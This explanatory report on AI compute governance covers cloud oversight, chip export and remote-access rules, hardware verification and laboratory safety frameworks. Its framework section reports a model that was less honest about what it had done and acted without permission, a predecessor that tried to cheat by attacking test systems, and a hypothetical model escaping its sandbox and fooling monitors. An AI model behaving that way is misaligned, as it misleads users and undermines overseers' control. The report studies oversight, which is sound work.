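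Such a licence would have less effect once the chips arrived, because they would keep working even if the buyer broke its promise. It would also miss most of today's frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not need an export licence to use chips in the United States, so covering them would require a domestic licence, which is a much bigger political step. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to enforce a domestic licence, in which cloud companies could refuse to serve AI developers that lacked one.

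### What a cloud provider could check

Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to banks, which have to verify their customers' identities, keep records and help stop money laundering. A compute provider would likewise identify anyone renting enough chips to train a frontier model and record how much computing power they used. It would work out whether the customer was training a model, report large training runs to the government, and refuse service to customers who broke the rules.

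The provider can do much of this with information it already collects for billing. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the customer can have used at most

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The bill alone therefore shows that the customer has not crossed California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on these chips, though it may have crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the provider's usage data show that the chips averaged 40 percent of full speed, the total was about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

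Usage data can also help show whether chips were training a model or answering users' questions. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data. Chips that answer users' questions tend to work in smaller groups and are busier when more people are awake. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably develop ways to recognise training from such patterns, but warn that customers might try to disguise it. A customer could also divide its work among several providers so that none of them saw the total, though a regulator could work it out by combining their records.

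Cloud providers cannot currently tell what data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless they have direct access to the customer's code and data. This seriously limits their use in enforcing safety rules, because they could tell a regulator that a developer had trained a model above the threshold but not whether the developer had tested it. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, though this needs more research.

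### American rules on cloud customers

The 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make American compute providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers developing frontier models. But the department had not finalised even the rule for foreign customers when President Trump revoked the order.

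Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would restrict foreign adversaries' cloud access to American technology. The bill had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

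The Commerce Department then issued its own rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a figure of about 330, but for newer chips with more than twice the TPP.

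The limit is low compared with what a frontier developer needs. For 16-bit numbers, which are common in training, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Running constantly at that speed, a customer would need about five months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than four years to reach 10²⁶.

The rule also brings back customer identification in another form. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Chips already in place can need a new authorisation if the data centre starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS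 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, so their deadline is mid-February 2027.

The bureau's power to do all this is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed new powers from Congress. A company that challenged the rule in court could cite both.

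Like the January rule, this one regulates who uses the chips. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but otherwise applies regardless of what a customer is training or how carefully. A French start-up with no Chinese owners could rent 10,000 chips without having to show that it had taken any safety measures. The rule also formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of certain model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

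### Developers with their own data centres

Cloud oversight works best when the provider and the developer are separate companies. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so no outside provider would check its identity, report its training runs or decide whether to refuse it service. Meta also uses its computing power mainly internally.

Close partnerships create a weaker version of the same problem. Microsoft has supplied computing power to OpenAI and invested in it, and Amazon and Google have done the same with Anthropic. A provider that reported its partner for breaking a rule could lose a very large customer and reduce the value of its own investment.

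Heim and colleagues would treat a developer that runs its own data centres as a compute provider, so that it could not avoid the rules by calling its use of chips internal. The regulator would still rely on the developer's own account, but could check the reported computing power against chip deliveries or the site's electricity use. Either comparison could expose a large unreported cluster, but it would be harder to tell from outside whether the chips had trained one large model or many small ones.

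### The privacy objection

Companies keep valuable secrets in the cloud, including their training methods and their customers' personal data. If cloud providers had to monitor what companies do there for the government, they might expose those secrets, and officials might use the information for other purposes. Foreign companies would have particular reason to worry about an American provider reporting on them to the US government.

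Heim and colleagues reply that a provider can estimate the size and type of a computation without reading the customer's code or data, because it already has most of the information it needs. They would also limit the scheme to customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The vast majority of cloud customers, such as a hospital storing its records or a shop running its website, would be far below that level.

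This answers the objection about ordinary customers better than the one about foreign customers. Heim and colleagues accept that other governments' concerns about privacy and oversight need to be addressed, and that the scheme depends on many countries adopting it. Otherwise, developers could move their training to a country with looser rules.

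## Hardware checks on where chips are and what they compute

A regulator overseeing a company that runs its own data centres has to rely largely on what the company reports. Some researchers want the chips, or instruments attached to them, to supply evidence of where the chips are or what kind of work they do that is harder to falsify. Nvidia already offers software that reports a chip's location, and methods of recognising AI training have worked in experiments. Some designs would also make chips block work that a regulator has not allowed, but these remain largely proposals.

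### Measuring distance by delay

Many modern AI chips hold a secret key that they can use to sign messages and prove their identity. A server at a known location can check where a chip is by sending it a random number and timing how long the chip takes to sign and return it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips.

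Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than

200 × 5 = 1,000 km

from the server. It is usually closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment takes time to respond. A server in Singapore that received this reply could rule out Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, since a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre, so a cautious regulator might allow for 1,500 km instead of 1,000.

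An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because an ordinary computer near the server could then answer in the chip's place. If an owner disconnected the chip, the missing reply would give the regulator a reason to investigate but would not show where the chip had gone.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

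Customers install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program on their servers to send data about their chips to an Nvidia cloud service. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it became generally available in May 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips it adds cryptographic proof that the parts are genuine and correctly configured. It also supports the older Hopper generation, including the H200s that Nvidia has sold to China, but without this proof.

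Customers could at first decline to use Nvidia's monitoring software, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that not all customers who installed it sent Nvidia their location data automatically. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported coverage of more than 100,000 chips and said that Nvidia also planned physical inspections. But Nvidia has given no timetable for the requirement and no penalty for ignoring it.

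The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its supporters described it as a location-verification bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The committee's text was milder. It did not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch, and it let some existing business practices count as security mechanisms, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

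By November the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the final bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century. The Act would require a mechanism to either track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. If inventory monitoring is enough, a chipmaker might comply by counting the chips at a customer's site, but such a count was disputed in the Megaspeed case.

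The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that built-in location checks would make American chips less secure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that officials could safely approve more exports if they could check where chips went. The security risk depends on the design. A function that only signs a random number gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that can switch the chip off.

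Location checks do not show who is using a chip, so they would not catch a Chinese company that rents chips abroad.

### Inspecting a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to find out what a company has trained. The method is still only a design, and using it would require solving several technical problems.

While a model trains, each chip holds part of the model's weights in memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) would save a copy of those weights and compute a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server the regulator trusts, and the developer would keep the copy of the weights. The developer could not predict these moments, so it could not swap in harmless weights beforehand.

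A snapshot on its own is just a long list of numbers, so the developer would also keep a training record containing the data in the order the model saw it, the training settings, and full copies of the weights from different points in the run. An inspector would pick a chip at random, check its serial number, look for signs of tampering and read its hashes. The developer would then have to produce a training record that accounts for each snapshot.

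Repeating the whole training run to check the record would take as much computation as the original, so Shavit suggests repeating a few short stretches. The inspector would start from one saved copy of the weights, train on the recorded data, and check whether the result was close to the next saved copy. An exact match is unlikely, because small hardware errors make results differ even when the record is accurate. The check would run on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the inspector would never see the developer's data or weights.

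Inspectors would not need to visit many chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and the regulator wants a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Spread over a year, the run would occupy only 314 chips at the speed Shavit assumes. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so the chance that it saves at least one in a 30-day monitoring period is 1 − *e*⁻³, or 95 percent. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is then

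*q* = (314 / 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.00298.

All of *n* inspections miss the run with probability (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. To bring this down to 10 percent, the regulator needs

*n* = log(0.1) / log(1 − *q*) ≈ 771

inspections a year, or about 63 a month. Fewer than 1 percent of the chips would receive a visit each year.

A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip saved it after the run had passed the limit, so the figure applies to runs at least twice as large as the limit. To catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a regulator would have to use half that amount in the calculation, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

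The number of inspections also grows in proportion to the number of chips. Shavit estimates that a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Monitoring the whole stock together would also help detect a secret run to which several companies each contributed a few chips. But inspectors would need a register of every chip's owner, which Shavit would start at the few factories that can make the chips.

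The register would have gaps from the start, because companies have already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, some without the necessary security features. Developers might also forge training records. Researchers have fooled earlier methods of checking such records, and Shavit knows of none that is provably secure. A developer could make forgery harder by committing to its data before training began. But this does not easily work for reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, because the model produces much of its own training data as it learns.

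### Recognising training from outside

Companies also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no reliable way for a chip to distinguish this work from training, so some chips would have had to be exempt from the snapshots. More recently, researchers have run experiments to look for physical differences. Training involves extra steps to calculate and apply changes to the weights, and these steps change how much power and memory the chip uses.

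In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings such as power, temperature and memory use once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. From these readings alone, their program could tell with 98.2 percent accuracy whether a chip was training an AI model. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the researchers disguised the training in ways that were new to the program.

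False alarms would be common even if no one disguised their training runs. The program caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work. If 100 of a cloud provider's 10,000 jobs were training runs, it would catch 99 of them and also flag about 300 other jobs. A regulator could use the result to decide where to look more closely, but not as proof of a violation. The program could also help uncover a training run split among several cloud providers, since each could recognise its own part.

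A company that owns its chips could send the regulator false readings, because it controls the software that reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that software by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200 chip. Five seconds of measurement distinguished training, answering questions and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent, and an improved detector still caught most of the disguised runs. A regulator would need access to the data centre to install such probes, and probably staff there to guard them. The experiment also covered only one chip and fairly small models. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, explores signals that might be useful if an inspector can trust neither the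 chip nor the computer it sits in.

Inspectors could also monitor a data centre's connection to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would compute a hash of everything that passes in or out. The operator would keep the data itself. Later, the inspector would choose some of the hashes, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would check that they came from the work the operator had declared. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one of them with a probability of

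1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 percent,

however much data the centre handled. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The device would detect a secret training run only when someone tried to send the results out through the network. Someone could also carry the finished model out on a drive, so the building would need guards. Recording traffic between the servers inside would reveal more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers this option but warns that recording each individual chip's traffic would be very difficult.

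### Chips that enforce a limit

With offline licensing, a chip would do a fixed amount of work and then stop or slow down until its owner entered a new licence signed by the regulator. The chip would check the signature itself, without an internet connection. Rahman and Tajdari cite Petrie's 2025 proposal to use chip firmware to enforce export controls this way.

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use up a licence for 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days at full speed. A company with 10,000 such chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before it needed new licences. If the company refused to provide its safety test results, the regulator could withhold the new licences, and training would stop within about a month. An ordinary export licence gives a government no such power over chips whose export it has already approved.

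Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let a regulator set more detailed rules and update them later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes chips that would keep verifiable records of training runs and limit the computing power available to any work without such a record. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines the most ambitious version, in which the chip could prove or enforce any property of a computation without revealing its contents. A regulator could then require approval for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or prevent chips from running a large model unless an approved evaluator had signed its weights.

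Nvidia set a modest precedent by using firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips, as Shavit points out. But a government that wanted to train a secret model could spend far more on breaking such a limit than a cryptocurrency miner could. Security experts generally assume that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so Shavit also wants inspectors to examine chips for damage. A limit on the size of a training run would be especially hard to enforce if a company spread the run over many sites, because the chips would have to detect that they were working on the same model.

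Chipmakers and their customers may also resist. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to anyone, and foreign buyers would worry that the US government might stop renewing their licences during a trade dispute. Jacobs notes that Nvidia left the ability to disable chips out of Fleet Intelligence to avoid such fears. Existing chips could gain an offline licence only if their owners accepted new firmware, which smugglers would have good reason to refuse.

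### Evidence of training and evidence of safety

Proof of how much training a company did, like a cloud provider's records, does not show whether the company tested the model or added safeguards. Cankaya and colleagues, for example, explicitly leave checking whether the recorded work complied with the rules to a later stage.

More detailed evidence would help with some safety measures:

| Safety measure | What hardware evidence could establish | What would remain unknown |
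|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Which data the developer used, from a verified training record | Whether the filter removed the right material |
| Safety training | That the training took place | Whether the model still refuses when users disguise a request |
| Capability testing | How the model scores on agreed tests in a trusted cluster | Whether the tests bring out everything the model can do |
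| Input and output filters | Very little, unless the chip checks which programs run | Whether the filters work for every customer |
| Weight security | That an undeclared copy left through a monitored network | Whether someone carried out a copy by hand |
| Monitoring of agents | That a monitoring program ran, if the chip can verify it | Whether anyone acted on its warnings |

Confidential computing comes closest to closing this gap. A developer loads its model and an evaluator loads the test questions into protected hardware, and each side learns only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers some uses of this possible on today's chips. A regulator could use it to confirm that a specific set of weights had passed a specific test. The regulator would also have to confirm that the developer was offering customers those same weights, and somebody would still have to decide which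 tests were good enough.

### Agreements between states

Verification is harder when the party being inspected is a government. A company that hides a data centre risks discovery by its own country's police and tax officials, but a government can order its officials to help hide one. Some methods also lose their value, such as looking for unusually large computing jobs. These stand out among the jobs of a cloud provider's many customers, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a state is in effect a single customer and can divide its work into small, ordinary-looking jobs.

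According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, rival states would need hardware that detects attempted tampering, and both sides would have to check it for hidden back doors. They would also have to protect chips from smuggling or alteration on the way to the data centre. Even then, a developer could escape location checks by renting chips in a country outside the agreement.

Each state would also want to limit what its rival learned, since even the location and size of a data centre could reveal military secrets. The Board suggests adding tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors to existing data centres. These would show how much energy the chips used and how they communicated, but nothing about what they computed. For the most sensitive work, rival states could jointly build and guard neutral data centres. Cankaya and colleagues' device would let each side check the other's part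 of the equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor its rival supplied.

Experts disagree widely about whether chips could ever provide evidence that rival states would trust. The estimates collected by the Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Because advanced chip mechanisms would take years to spread even if they worked, the Board recommends starting with simpler methods, such as self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails. It also considers it technically feasible for developers to notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and for compute providers to confirm the notification before granting access to the chips.

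## Safety frameworks and voluntary commitments of AI laboratories

Hardware records could show that a developer ran a particular test, but someone still has to choose the tests and decide what happens when a model fails one. At present, developers mostly make these choices themselves and publish them in a safety framework. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

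### From a dangerous capability to a release

A framework consists largely of if-then rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal version in which the developer picks one measure of how dangerous a model is and another of how well its safeguards work. If the danger measure reaches a set level, the developer pauses until the safeguard measure reaches a matching level. The early frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* all had conditions for halting development and deployment. They typically called for tests during training, before release and after release.

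OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is a well-documented example. The company's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level of cyber capability and a "Critical" level above it. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-protected target.

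On 7 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, before it was sure that these precautions were needed.

OpenAI next tried to settle the question by running Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, but it might have seen some of these flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser,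 and it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added filters, and had automated monitors read the model's reasoning and stop unauthorised actions. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced cyber abilities. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

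This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 percent.

Real attempts are not independent, and the filters and account checks should catch some of the ones the model fails to refuse. Still, OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to failing.

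OpenAI also tested what Astra might do without a malicious user. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although a model that recognised it was being tested would produce the same result.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of the board, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Google DeepMind gives a similar role to internal councils, and Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI described its process fairly loosely in November, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

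The framework led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict access to a product it could have sold more widely. But OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose most of the tests and judged its own safeguards.

### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomed the decision and OpenAI's openness about it.

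The cancellation is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that they would do so when a lot of money was at stake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misleads its customers is a bad product as well as a safety risk. OpenAI was also already selling another model, less than a month old, and hoped to reuse the cancelled model's base for later versions. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that gave dangerous help to a few of them.

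### Safety cases

The day the cancellation became public, OpenAI also proposed a stricter training procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

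British nuclear regulators introduced safety cases in 1965, and the method later spread to other industries, including cars and healthcare. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to AI companies, which should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that an AI safety case can use. A developer can argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. OpenAI could no longer use the first argument for Astra's cyber abilities, so it had to rely on the other two.

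Suppose a company wants to show that a model in training will not attack outside systems. It might argue that the model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, and that monitors would miss 10 percent of escapes. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.1 percent. This calculation assumes that the two failures are unrelated. A model skilled enough to escape may also be good at fooling monitors, and then the risk could be close to 1 percent. If the company writes its argument down, a reviewer can find and challenge that assumption.

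OpenAI's proposal has several steps, which Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes in detail:

1. The training team writes a case that covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
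4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
5. If a new discovery undermines the case, such as a security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

Each reviewer has a veto, so one worried reviewer can stop a run without persuading the others. But all the reviewers work for the company, and they may rely on the same evidence. The board's safety committee would have access to the case, and OpenAI would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

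OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's training guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

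Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Developers write most AI safety cases after the model exists, and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can lead to "paper safety", in which the document merely approves a decision the company has already made.

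OpenAI's proposal partly answers this objection because it requires the argument before a training run continues. But a separate argument for one stage of training can still miss problems that began earlier. Feakins and colleagues criticise researchers for splitting up the process this way.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

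The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any company on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The four figures in the last column average 53.75 percent, so the overall figure is consistent with weighting the four areas equally. A company that cared mainly about one area, such as security, might rank the frameworks differently.

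The scores are low partly because the companies are being compared with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. But each best practice in the table is one that at least one AI company has already promised to follow, so a typical company could triple its score without inventing anything new. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy established arrangements from other industries, yet seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

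Vague wording is a more basic problem. Companies often write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise only to keep risk "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues conclude that frameworks currently work better for a company's own planning than for letting outsiders hold it to account.

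The scores measure what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may act differently in practice. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing its practices, and a careful company that publishes little could score low.

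Employees' accounts give some idea of how laboratories behave in practice. David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned in 2026. He wrote that the company was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two other employees had emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. These accounts come from a few people at one company, but they describe conduct that could not be detected by scoring a laboratory's documents.

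### Rules that their author can change

A company can change its own safety framework. In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. It dropped this unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the old promise, Anthropic would publish roadmaps of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

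Anthropic objected to acting alone while competitors moved ahead. It also argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace of development and the careful company would no longer be able to study the most capable models. This argument has some force if a rival can quickly take the place of the company that pauses.

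Critics worried about what would replace the old promise. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, told TIME that without a fixed point at which development had to stop, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that if companies measure their risks against those of competitors, they could weaken their standards together while each truthfully claimed to be no worse than the rest.

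The new condition is also hard to check, because Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. No leading company had kept such a lead for long by 2026, so a promise that applies only to a clear leader may rarely apply to anyone. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and that it told TechCrunch the delay had nothing to do with any safety incident.

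Companies sometimes have good reasons to change their safety frameworks. Altman said that older frameworks, including OpenAI's own, dealt mainly with the release of finished models and too little with the dangers of developing them. A company that could never change its framework would be stuck with that mistake, and would probably promise less to begin with. But when a company does not explain a change, outsiders have difficulty telling whether it improves the framework or weakens it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification.

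Legal duties to follow a published framework make it riskier for a company to change the framework, but they also affect what the company publishes. In May 2026, OpenAI produced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) explains that its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. A company with two documents can keep its more ambitious promises out of the one that regulators are most likely to enforce.

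### Promises made together

A joint commitment addresses part of Anthropic's complaint, because a company that keeps it doesn't have to act alone. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included having outsiders test models before release and protecting model weights.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, but the public could not tell.

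At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four others joined them later. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The promise had an effect, since 12 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025 and only a few had one before the summit. However, the companies scored low on stating acceptable risk, which was the central part of the promise. Most published a framework without clearly defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable.

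In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a more ambitious agreement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic accepted the first proposal unilaterally. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's later arrangements fell short of that promise.

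The second part won support in principle but few specific promises. OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Sam Altman of OpenAI added that pacing did not mean stopping, and that the company would most clearly need the government's help with international coordination. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the Trump administration opposed a slowdown, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

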